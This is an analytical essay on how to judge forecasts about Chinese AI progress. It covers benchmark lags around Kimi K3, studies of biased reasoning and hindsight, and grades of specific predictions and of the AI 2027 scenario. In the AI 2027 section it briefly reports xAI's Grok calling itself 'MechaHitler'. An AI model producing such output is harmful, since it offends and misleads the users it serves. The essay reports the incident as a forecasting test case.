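People who had followed the measurements had less reason to be surprised. Epoch AI had found lags of four to 14 months since 2023. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that, just before K3, UK AISI had estimated that the best Chinese open-weight AI models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lag that scaling01 calculated for K3 on Epoch's index, 4.4 to 5.3 months, is within both ranges, toward the low end.

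The forecasts for early 2027 were not falsified either, at least on that index. They were about an AI model as strong as Fable 5, and K3 scored about 4.5 points lower. Gordon based his description, "Fable-level territory", on Moonshot's claims, and wrote that it depended on whether those claims held up.

All of this relies on an unofficial score of 155.5, which scaling01 calculated from about ten benchmarks within days of the announcement. The 90% range was 153.9 to 158.2, which covers almost four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. The score is therefore not precise enough to show that K3 is "exactly on the Chinese trend line", as Mowshowitz writes.

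Suppose people who think China follows at a steady distance expected K3 to score 155.5, and people who think it is overtaking expected 160. Both forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of two points (all these figures are illustrative). A true score of 155.5 would favour the steady view by about 12 to 1. A true score of 158.2, the top of scaling01's range, would favour the overtaking view by a little under 2 to 1. Anyone settling a bet about K3 should therefore use Epoch's own score, which is fitted to more benchmarks, rather than the launch-week figure.

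First impressions were too high, judging by the early figure. Before the calculation, scaling01's followers had guessed 158 to 159, and scaling01 had guessed 156 to 157.

Which trend K3 followed also depends on the index. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 puts K3 about one and a half months behind, compared with the almost three months expected for a Chinese AI model from the trend lines. K3 broke the trend on that index, but scaling01 thinks only later Chinese releases can show whether it was an outlier.

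Mowshowitz also argues that the months are "denser now", so a lag of four to seven months represents about as much progress as six to ten did a year earlier. By this argument, the American lead could hold even if the lag shrank. This is doubtful on Epoch's index, where the frontier has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. It may be true of other measures, such as the length of task that AI models can complete, but if he means one of those, he should name it before the next release.

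Stock prices are a poor guide to which side the event supports. The day after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that shares in the chipmaker TSMC had fallen 7%, although its quarterly operating profit had jumped 77%. Investors were evidently surprised, but chip shares had already been falling. Z.ai's shares also lost almost 30%, which fits a bet on Moonshot against its Chinese competitors better than a bet on China against America.

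Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, updated moderately. He thought K3 had cut the lag from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. He also wrote that K3 should raise most people's probability that China will take the lead outright, even if they still consider that unlikely.

### Two studies of the death penalty

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, an experiment on how people treat evidence they dislike. From 151 undergraduates, they chose 24 who supported the death penalty and thought it deterred murderers, and 24 who opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two studies that the psychologists had invented.

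One study compared murder rates in 14 American states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states in which only one state of each pair had it. For half of the students, the first study showed that murder rates had fallen in 11 of the 14 states, and the second showed that the death-penalty state had the higher murder rate in eight of the ten pairs. For the other half, the psychologists swapped the conclusions. Every student saw one study on each side, and because of the swap, a preference for one of the methods could not explain the results.

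The students rated how convincing they found each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.4 to the study that showed deterrence and −1.8 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. Each group found serious faults in a method when its result contradicted their view. At the end, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become more hostile to it.

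Later research supports the finding of biased ratings better than the finding of polarisation. Arthur Miller and colleagues found in 1993 that students again preferred the study that agreed with their views. But the students became more extreme mainly by their own account, and the researchers did not find the same movement when they compared attitudes measured before and after. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao reported in 1996 that polarisation was only one of several common reactions. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, reports three large survey experiments, one of which also used evidence about the death penalty. On average, people on both sides moved a little in the direction of the evidence they had read.

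Opponents in the dispute over China's AI progress will probably find fault with each other's benchmarks, but that doesn't mean showing them evidence is useless or makes matters worse.

It can also be reasonable to find more fault with unwelcome evidence. In 2011 physicists in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Most of their colleagues suspected an equipment fault, and the team later found a loose cable. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that it is reasonable to judge a study partly by what one already knows. But they objected when people who had discounted a study because of a belief then treated the remaining evidence as new support for that belief.

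In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two remedies. Asking people to be as fair as possible made little difference. It helped much more to ask them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

That question is useful for judging the reactions to K3. If K3 had led in hard mathematics and come tenth in front-end code, Axios would hardly have declared the American lead safe because of the code. Mowshowitz discounts K3's benchmark results partly because Moonshot ran every test at the maximum effort setting. That objection is sensible if he would also raise it against an American company that did the same.

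### Almost right, too early or unlucky

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from specialists in politics and economics, and he described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In part of this work he asked experts how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. From each expert's two answers he could calculate a likelihood ratio, and so how much the outcome should change that expert's confidence in their view.

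Experts whose forecasts had come true readily became more confident, but those whose forecasts had failed lost much less confidence than they should have, given their own estimates. Tetlock's "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, adjusted least. His "foxes", who draw on many ideas, adjusted considerably more, but still too little.

Tetlock listed seven defences that the experts used. For example, some experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that the August 1991 coup had nearly succeeded.

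| Defence | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast were not met | The forecaster named the conditions beforehand |
| An outside shock intervened | The shock was independent of the disputed question, and a rival view did not predict it |
| It almost happened | The near miss is well documented and was unlikely on the rival view |
| It will still happen, only later | The forecaster gives a new date and accepts some loss of confidence |
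| Such things are unpredictable | The forecaster had given probabilities close to the base rate |
| I erred on the safer side | The forecaster had said which error would be worse, and gave the probability separately |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | The forecaster's other forecasts are well calibrated |

The second column is not Tetlock's. It follows from asking whether the forecaster could have written the defence into the forecast beforehand.

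To find out how common the defences were, Tetlock asked experts how strongly they agreed with arguments of each kind. Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed more strongly with most of them than experts who had been right. The imbalance was clearest in claims of a near miss, since experts often said they had almost been right after a failed forecast but seldom said they had almost been wrong after a successful one. Forecasters who blame luck for a failure should also take less credit for their successes, to allow for the part luck played in them.

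Several of these defences appeared within days of K3's release. scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their best AI models because of legal uncertainty, and wrote that nobody would be talking about catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. The claim is that the United States almost had a clear lead among released models. It was a fair claim because the models would either come out and widen the gap in points or fail to. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch's index, so the frontier had gained 14 points in less than six months, as many as it usually gains in a year.

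However, holding AI models back can explain a shrinking lag only if companies now do it for longer than they used to. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) counter that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Even if Anthropic had finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable 5 only 114 days later.

Cloutier and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which had said that Chinese companies had too little compute. Its founder, Dylan Patel, responded to K3 by saying that a small, very talented team had made up for much of the deficit, and that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. In the first remark, he admits that talent matters more than the firm's earlier statement suggested. The second amounts to a claim that the forecast's conditions were not met, which would have been more convincing if he had made it a week earlier.

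In August SemiAnalysis published its own comparison of open-weight and closed AI models. Open-weight models had taken eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and less than five to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The firm wrote that K3 might even outscore Fable 5 on its selection of benchmarks, but that its staff still preferred Fable for daily work. Their reasons included Anthropic's better tools and how easily companies can train for public benchmarks. Whether K3 refuted the sentence from July now depends on whether "truly" reaching the frontier means matching benchmark scores or being the model SemiAnalysis's staff prefer to use.

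People who declare the rival the winner also shield their claim from contrary evidence. Axios acknowledged that new American AI models might restore some of the American lead, but wrote that even then, China had shown it could close the gap quickly. A renewed lead would therefore not count against the article.

### When trust decides the direction

The mechanisms so far all involve bias, but in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and still change their beliefs in opposite directions. This can happen when a further belief, such as one about who produced the evidence, affects how they interpret it. It can't happen if the evidence depends only on the disputed claim and they agree how likely that evidence is if the claim is true and if it is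 false.

Suppose an evaluator reports that China lags far behind. An honest evaluator publishes such a report with probability 0.9 if the gap is large and 0.2 if it is small. A slanted one does so with probability 0.5 if the gap is large and 0.9 if it is small, because it most wants to reassure the public when the lead is in danger. (All figures in this example are illustrative.)

Two readers both start 50% sure that the gap is large. The first is 90% sure that the evaluator is honest. For her, the probability of the report is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 if the gap is large, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 if it is small. Her belief in a large gap rises to 0.86/(0.86 + 0.27), or about 76%.

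The second reader gives honesty only a 20% probability. His two probabilities are 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76, so after reading that China is far behind, his belief that it is falls to about 43%. With these numbers, the same will happen to anyone who gives honesty a probability below about 36%.

Distrust alone would not have lowered the second reader's belief. If he thought a slanted evaluator would report a lag 90% of the time whatever the truth, his belief would rise slightly, to 54%. It falls only because he thinks a slanted evaluator is more likely to report a lag when the gap is small. A critic who takes a test as proof of the opposite of its result should be able to defend that assumption, which is much stronger than the claim that the testers have a stake in the outcome.

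CAISI's critics usually dispute only the quality of its evidence. In his 2025 essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford accused NIST, CAISI's parent agency, of presenting an open-weight AI model as a security threat without good evidence. Even if such complaints are justified, they are mostly reasons to give CAISI's figures less weight, not to believe the opposite.

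A critic of the joint K3 test could point to two details. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared K3 with versions that the public can't use. This is the right way to measure the most the systems can do, but not what a customer can do with them. The testers also estimated K3's overall hacking skill from a single benchmark. But UK AISI and CAISI disclosed both facts themselves, and they also reported that K3 beat GLM-5.2 and once completed the whole network attack.

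Independent evidence would help the two readers more than an argument about motives. Suppose a second evaluator, independent of the first and considered 90% likely to be honest by both readers, also reports a large gap. The first reader rises from 76% to 91% and the second from 43% to 71%, so they now move in the same direction. Something like this evidence exists for K3. Mowshowitz cites a private security test that placed K3 a tier below Sol, and a tester calling himself s1r1us who was disappointed that it did worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his tests. Neither tester is a government agency. The benchmark with the 41 browser flaws is also public, and Moonshot planned to release the weights, which would let anyone with enough hardware repeat the test.

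### From the frontier to talent, electricity and customers

People can also keep a conclusion by switching to a different argument for it. Qian describes what she calls the "but China" bundle, a collection of arguments that China is winning even though benchmarks show it behind. Some concern AI's inputs, such as talent, electricity and data. Others concern its results, such as sales, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. Someone who loses the argument about frontier capability can move on to any of these without admitting that anything has changed.

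Qian examines each input. Prominent researchers have returned to China, among them Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. As for data, Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and the big Chinese platforms block outside crawlers. She concludes that none of these advantages would let China overtake the United States while American companies temporarily slowed down.

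In her view, people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for usable capabilities and single examples for the whole picture. She thinks they do this because they fear losing a race and notice whatever confirms that fear. Her argument about the inputs is convincing over a short period but weaker over ten years, because a country can train researchers and build chip factories in that time.

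Her diagnosis of fear is harder to test, and it could itself become a defence, because a critic can attribute every worry about China to anxiety without answering it. SemiAnalysis's preference for Fable also shows that Americans who think their country is ahead can switch from judging models by benchmarks to judging them by usefulness when a Chinese model does well on the benchmarks.

The outputs may matter in their own right. Fedasiuk told The Washington Post that the question was whether the United States or China would supply the "digital lifeblood" of the world economy. Axios likewise ended its article with customers who choose a cheaper alternative. The United States could hold a five-month lead while most of the world runs on Chinese AI models, and a government could reasonably care more about which models the world uses. But Fedasiuk and Axios had also said that China had erased the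 lead or caught up at the frontier, and a large market share would not make that true.

Adoption can also influence the frontier. Lambert argues that good open-weight AI models reduce American companies' profits and share prices, which leaves less money for the next generation of models. He doesn't expect this to push OpenAI or Anthropic out of the top group. But if he is right about the mechanism, a forecast of future capability should include sales, even though they don't measure the current lag.

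Anyone who moves the argument to adoption needs evidence about adoption, and the evidence for K3 was mixed. According to The Decoder, an average task on Artificial Analysis's tests cost $0.94 with K3, $1.04 with Sol and $1.80 with Opus 4.8, so K3 was much cheaper than Opus 4.8 but only slightly cheaper than Sol, its other American competitor. Demand was so high that it exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers.

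## Judging old forecasts when nothing was agreed

Most of the disputed forecasts about Chinese AI had no resolution criterion, and anyone who adds one now already knows how the forecast will resolve under it. A judge can still work out what a fair reader would have taken each forecast to mean at the time, and which events it implied were unlikely. The main difficulty is that the judge already knows about DeepSeek and Kimi K3, and people who know a result are bad at reconstructing how likely it once seemed.

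### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, students read a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the war ended. The other four groups each read that a different outcome had occurred.

| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that it happened |
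|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Three of the four outcomes were false, so knowledge of history can't explain the pattern. The students' views about which details in the account mattered also depended on the outcome they had read. Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as if they had not known the outcome, or as other students who did not know it would. Their answers still leaned towards the outcome they had read.

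People misremember their own forecasts in the same way. Before President Nixon visited Peking and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the students to recall their answers. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had for events they believed had happened.

Hindsight bias therefore makes judgments from memory unreliable on both sides of a dispute. A critic may remember China's rise as obvious, while a forecaster remembers half expecting it. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter wrote that everyone had surely expected China to follow quickly and asked whether anybody had suggested otherwise, which at least two of the people on the list had.

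Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1977 that hindsight bias shrank, but did not disappear, when people had to explain how the opposite result could have come about. Judges who do not know the result are a better remedy.

### Evidence that everyone already has

The philosopher Clark Glymour found a related problem in Bayes' rule itself, which he described in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). The rule can be written as

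P(H if E) = P(H) × P(E if H) / P(E)

where H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. Someone who already knows E gives it a probability of 1, whether or not H is true. Both P(E if H) and P(E) are then 1, and belief in H stays where it was. Yet physicists count Mercury's orbit, which had puzzled astronomers for decades, among the best early evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity.

One answer is to use the probability a person would have given E if they had not already known it. Glymour doubted that this number is always well defined. Another philosopher, Daniel Garber, proposed in 1983 that the new fact people learned in 1915 was that Einstein's theory implied the observed orbit.

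The likelihood ratio for an old forecast has to come from how probable R1 or K3 was under each view beforehand. The judge can look up those probabilities if the forecaster wrote them down. Otherwise, somebody has to estimate them while pretending not to know the result, which Fischhoff's students could not do.

The order of events also matters when people explain a result afterwards. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober compared two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before building a theory that fits them. Hitchcock and Sober asked whether Penny deserves more credit.

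Suppose Penny and Annie are both studying eight quarterly measurements of China's lag. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and will miss most of the points slightly. A curve with eight adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it overfits, meaning that it also follows the measurement errors, so it will probably do badly on the ninth quarter. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, while Annie could have achieved her perfect fit by overfitting.

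Annie's theory may still be as good as Penny's, or better because it uses more data, if everyone can see that she used a sound method, such as one that penalises each extra adjustable number. But nobody can count the adjustable parts of a newspaper column on why China was bound to catch up. In the dispute over Chinese AI, an explanation published after January 2025 should therefore get less credit than one published before then.

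### A procedure for old statements

These problems suggest the following order of work.

1. Find the exact words, the date and the context, including the question that the author was answering.
2. List the readings that a fair reader could have had at the time. The first commenter under the post by Larks complained that "China winning on AI" could refer to cyberattacks, economic growth or military power, among other things.
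3. For each reading, write down what it made unlikely, and which competing view made the same thing more likely.
4. Give the statement, without its author's name, to people who do not know the outcome. Ask them how probable several possible outcomes would be on each view.
5. Collect the author's other forecasts from the same period, or a random sample of them, since a critic's list usually contains only misses.
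6. Return a verdict.

Step 4 is the hardest. By 2026 nearly everyone interested in AI had heard of DeepSeek, but many did not know how far the best Chinese AI model lagged in a particular month. A judge can give those people a page of facts from the time of the forecast and then ask them about the lag. An AI model whose training data end before the event might also work, provided it cannot look up the answer.

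The judge can give one of four verdicts. A claim is *refuted* if it ruled out what happened, or made it at least 20 times less likely than the competing view did (the threshold is illustrative). It is *weakened* if it made what happened less likely by a smaller factor that is still clearly above one. It is *not tested* if its meaning is clear but events so far were about equally likely on both views, or if its conditions have not arisen. It is *too vague to test* if fair readings of it lead to different verdicts and the context does not favour one reading. If a claim has passed a fair test, the judge should instead report that it held up.

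Nobody seems to have asked a blind panel to judge the predictions about China. Any verdict on them comes from people who know the result, so it deserves less confidence.

### Connor Leahy's "no appreciable risk"

The list on LessWrong quotes Leahy as saying "No...There is no appreciable risk from non-Western countries", followed by an emphatic "whatsoever". The list leaves out the question he was answering. Leahy defended the remark as a description of the situation when he made it.

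He gave an interview in the same period, after Google launched its chatbot Bard in 2023. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research*, he called Chinese companies "really far behind" and added a forecast: "I don't expect them to catch up anytime soon."

The description was accurate, since no Chinese AI model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. The forecast in the interview has been weakened. Chinese companies have not caught up with the frontier, so nothing has strictly contradicted the forecast, but they have cut the lag by about half since then, which a person who expected them to stay far behind would have thought unlikely. The sentence on the list is too vague to test, because it can be read as either a true description or a doubtful forecast.

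Leahy's critics could object that this judges him too leniently, because a risk always concerns the future. To use his own comparison, an economist who said in 2006 that there was no appreciable *risk* of a recession would deserve little credit in 2008. The objection is stronger because Leahy believed that the decisive period for AI had begun, and predicted that the world would end before more than 10% of cars on the road were autonomous. If he expected so little time to remain, a statement about present risk would cover most of the future that matters.

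But "no appreciable risk" also fits badly with the numbers he gave. When asked who would build transformative AI if nothing changed, he gave OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic a combined 70% or 80% chance and spread the rest over everyone else, including companies that did not exist yet. That leaves some chance for a Chinese company, though he did not say how much. He may have overstated his view in the quoted sentence.

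The same interview includes three of his other forecasts. He expected Anthropic to catch up with OpenAI, which it did. He dismissed Google's chances, but its Gemini models later joined the best in the world. He thought China's attempt to match TSMC, the leading chipmaker, was slowly failing, and Huawei's chips were still about two generations behind in 2026. Getting two out of three right is respectable, but three forecasts from one conversation are weak evidence of anyone's skill.

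### Gwern's fast follower

Gwern's comment of November 2024 contains several claims, and his critics and defenders tended to judge it as a whole.

| Claim | What it made unlikely | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese researchers follow up superbly but avoid daring leaps | a Chinese result that others hurry to copy | weakened |
| Nobody at the top is interested in an AI arms race | joint planning by state and industry to stay at the frontier | weakened |
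| There is no Chinese Manhattan Project | a state-run project with much of the country's compute | held up so far |
| China can catch up "a few years later" | a lag of only months, if this is a forecast | too vague to test |
| If America gets AGI first, other countries will start to race | calm in other capitals after an American success | not tested |

R1 was an excellent follow-up to OpenAI's o1, as the first claim would lead people to expect. But within days, researchers elsewhere, including a team at Hugging Face, set out to reproduce R1. The claim made that somewhat unlikely, so this slightly weakens the claim, but Lovely was right that R1 did not refute it.

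The second claim was poorly supported even before DeepSeek released anything. Gwern presented it as a summary of what the physicist Steve Hsu had reported from a trip to China. A commenter on the post by Larks checked the transcript. Hsu had spoken of "quiet confidence", as Gwern wrote, but he meant confidence that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. He also mentioned national plans to build data centres and make the chips for them, and later added that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier. Gwern had described this confidence as apathy. The transcript is stronger evidence against the claim than R1 is, and Hsu deserves some credit for saying this before V3 came out.

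The best available evidence on the third claim is that nobody has reported such a project. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, says the team would probably have heard if the Party had consolidated China's AI projects. But the team admits it has no special knowledge of China, and a secret project would also go unreported.

If "a few years later" was a forecast of the lag, it was wrong, because the lag has averaged seven months. But the phrase could equally describe how long Chinese leaders felt they could safely wait. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* later described "fast follow" as a deliberate strategy in which China works hard on domestic chips and expects an advantage in applications. That supports Gwern's view of China as a follower, but not his view that it is relaxed about following.

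Gwern did not hedge his comment about the arms race. He was not just passing on Hsu's opinion, because he went on to argue from it that a race is easy to win when only one side is racing. His defenders can point out that he hedged in *The State of Chinese AI*, a longer piece from the same month, where he offered "an extreme bear case" for the sake of argument and wrote that he did not necessarily believe it very strongly. But that hedge applies to the essay and not to his comment about the arms race.

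In the essay, Gwern also told readers what to look for after 6, 12 and 18 months, which was rare in this dispute. In May 2025, they were to ask whether they were reading research papers in Mandarin, and where the result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from. In November 2025, they were to ask whether the best AI data centre was in mainland China, and in May 2026, whether they were using a Chinese AI model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better.

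The papers were still in English, the best data centre was still outside China, and the strongest AI models were still American. But R1 was arguably imitated at least as much as any American result of those six months. Gwern's narrative therefore passed most of its checks. The more ordinary view that China follows about six months behind did too, so the checks can't distinguish between them. They only count against people who expected China to leap ahead. Gwern was arguing against those people, and he pointed out that they had been announcing an imminent Chinese lead since at least 2019.

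Other parts of the essay looked wrong within two months. Gwern wrote that China's scattered chips were good only for small AI models and running existing ones, and that open models such as DeepSeek's had nothing in them "to really stir the animal spirits". DeepSeek then refuted the remark about small models by training V3, a very large model, on a single cluster, and R1 caused a stock market panic. Nothing yet supports his expectation that catching up would get harder with every increase in scale, but he was looking four years ahead, so it has not been tested.

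### Nathan Barnard's middle-income argument

In *China-AI forecasts* (February 2024), Barnard judged it "very unlikely" that China could meaningfully challenge companies in America and allied countries in the race for transformative AI without major political reforms. He did not expect such reforms while Xi Jinping was alive.

His argument was based on economic growth. Poor countries can reach middle income by building factories and moving people into cities. To get richer, they need new firms that work at the technological frontier, and in countries without the rule of law, elites tend to block such firms. Of 53 rich countries and territories that were neither oil states nor tiny, all had the rule of law, and all but Singapore and Hong Kong were democracies. Barnard concluded that China would probably stay at middle income, and he assumed that a country has to be rich to compete for the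 lead in AI.

A commenter under *China-AI forecasts* disputed that last assumption, arguing that average national income is a poor guide to what Chinese AI companies can do because Chinese high technology comes almost entirely from eight coastal provinces and municipalities. These have 480 million people and an income of about $18,000 a head, close to that of Latvia or Slovakia. A second commenter predicted that if an American company built AGI in 2026, China would have it within about a year. Another replied that the best Chinese laboratories were worse than second-tier American ones.

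These comments supply the competing view that step 3 requires. Suppose blind judges decide that a Chinese lag of under six months by mid-2026 had a 20% chance on Barnard's view and a 60% chance on the second commenter's. The likelihood ratio is then 3 to 1 against Barnard, which weakens his forecast. Most of the blame should fall on the assumption that a country must be rich to compete, because Chinese companies came close to the frontier while China was still a middle-income country. The result doesn't test his forecast of Chinese growth, which covers decades.

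Barnard could reply that a challenge in a race means a real chance of winning it, so a follower who stays five months behind with a small fraction of the leader's compute has not mounted one. Nobody has built transformative AI yet, and if an American company does so first, his forecast will look sound. This is a fair reading of "race" but a less natural reading of "meaningful challenge", and it would make the forecast compatible with almost anything short of a Chinese victory. Barnard had planned a second post on Chinese AI, where he might have had to say which meaning he intended.

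### Lovely's missing evidence

Lovely made a different kind of claim, that a congressional commission's report contained no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections that recommended an American programme to build it. A passage with such evidence would refute the claim, and anyone can look for one. Events in China, including DeepSeek's releases, can't refute it, so it should never have been on a list of bad predictions.

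The best argument against this verdict is that readers took more from the article than it literally said. Its message was that Americans were inventing an arms race, and a reader could easily conclude that China was not racing. Lovely drew a similar conclusion himself when he told a commenter that the commission's failure to find evidence was "pretty convincing evidence in itself."

That reply is a claim about China, and its strength depends on how careful the commission was. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful commission would have printed good evidence 80% of the time if China was racing, and something that looked like evidence 5% of the time if it was not. Its silence then favours "not racing" by 95 to 20, or almost 5 to 1. If a careless commission would have found the evidence only 30% of the time, and the 5% figure stays the same, the ratio is 95 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1. Lovely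 had argued in the same article that the commission was careless. Its report referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and treated OpenAI as an AI model. He was probably right, so the commission's silence was only weak evidence that China was not racing.

### When forecasters grade themselves

Unlike the forecasts on the LessWrong list, which a critic graded, AI 2027 was graded by its own writers. The scenario included many numbers so that they could check it later, and in early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo published the results for 2025.

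They estimated a pace for each quantity. A pace of 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means half as fast. The overall pace depended on how they combined these estimates. Averaging within categories, such as compute or revenue, and then across them gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap arises because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. For example, if all seven had a pace of 1 and the other eight a pace of 0.5, the plain average would be 73%, but counting compute as one of five equally weighted categories would give 60%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories and announced "roughly 65%", because they consider compute less informative about how fast AI capabilities are growing. Their reason is sensible and they published both results, but they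 chose between them after seeing the numbers.

Their worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score they found was 74.5%, for Anthropic's Opus 4.1, and they called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside grader, gave Opus 4.1 80% and cited 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, which was a month late but, in its view, "remarkably close". The higher scores probably come from letting the AI model make several attempts and submit the best. The scenario hadn't specified whether this was allowed, so both graders could defend their numbers. Even if the higher scores count, a month is a long delay for a forecast made in April about August.

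Progress on METR's time horizon ran at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast pace, depending on which version of the forecast is used. The first figure compares reality with a typical run of the team's forecasting model from April 2025, and the second with the team's published curve, which contained an error. A judge who starts from the exact words of the forecast should use 0.66, because readers saw that curve. The 1.04 figure is better evidence of whether the underlying model was any good.

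The lowest score, 17%, was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software. In a reply published in Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score came mostly from revising the estimate of uplift's level, not its growth. According to the AI Futures Project, the team wrote the scenario before METR published an experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and it set the starting point for early 2025 too high. By late 2025, uplift had only reached about the level the team had originally estimated for early 2025. The 17% therefore reflects an error about uplift at the time of writing as much as an error about its later growth.

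The graders had more freedom in judging the qualitative predictions, and they marked most of them as on pace. The scenario placed the leading company's rivals 3 to 9 months behind, but the graders noted that the real gap between the top American companies was closer to 0 to 2 months. A reader asked which company they thought was in the lead, since the forecast could not be graded without an answer. Another, commenting on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post, objected that claims about whether an AI model is "aligned" with its makers' wishes can't be graded until something goes badly wrong.

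The team had properly qualified one of its predictions in advance. The scenario said that late 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and a footnote in the original limited this to behaviour that users did not provoke. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The graders still listed the incident as a possible counterexample, because users had only partly provoked it.

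Later in 2026 the team regraded the scenario and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the change came from events and some from the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the team dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the miss on SWE-bench. It also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly gone well, so the selection does not look self-serving. But because the two grades cover different sets of predictions, the rise from 65% does not show how much AI progress sped up. The team's largest error was now about public interest in AI, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of it. They may be right, though people seldom question a measure on which they did well.

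The regrading also covered China. The scenario's section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", predicted the nationalised data centre that Lovely had borrowed as his threshold for racing. The team judged that this had not happened. They thought the scenario was basically right that the leading Chinese company would be about six months behind. Epoch's index suggested four months, which they considered too low because it implied that a Chinese model as strong as Mythos Preview already existed, and apparently none did.

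This grading is honest, but it does little to show whether the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence will come. Someone who expects AI progress to continue steadily, with no sudden jump, could also have got most of the 2025 numbers about right, and the team did not compare its scores with those of a rival scenario. A pace below 1 delays the scenario's later events. At 65%, and without further adjustments, the jump would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027. The team's method includes a check on whether reality is "veering off in a different direction entirely", but the team has not said what that would look like.

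*Situational Awareness* (2026), an outsider's scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, takes a step towards fixing this. The essay predicted AGI by 2027. The scorecard rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. The clearly wrong prediction was that open-source AI would fade, and it failed in large part because Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

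Even with a long record and public rules, forecasters who grade themselves have some discretion over middle categories such as partial hits. The State of AI Report now counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. Its earlier tally covered 59 forecasts, so if no old verdict has changed, the ten newest include two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate over the whole record is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count for half.

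## Writing the agreement before the result is known

Two people who disagree about something that hasn't happened yet can settle the terms before either knows whom the terms will favour, which Lovely and his critic never managed to do. Most of the work is finding a question on which they expect different results, and they have to do this before they word the agreement. Even an angry dispute may contain very few such questions.

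### Stating each other's view

Each side starts by writing down its own claim in a sentence or two, then the other side's claim with the best reasons for it. Each side then reads the other's account of its view and accepts or corrects it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a harder version in 2011, the "ideological Turing test", in which a person writes as if they held the opposing view and readers who do hold it try to spot the impostor.

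The easy version would have been enough for the disagreement on LessWrong. If the critic had been required to summarise Lovely's view, the two men would soon have noticed that one was discussing intent and the other capability.

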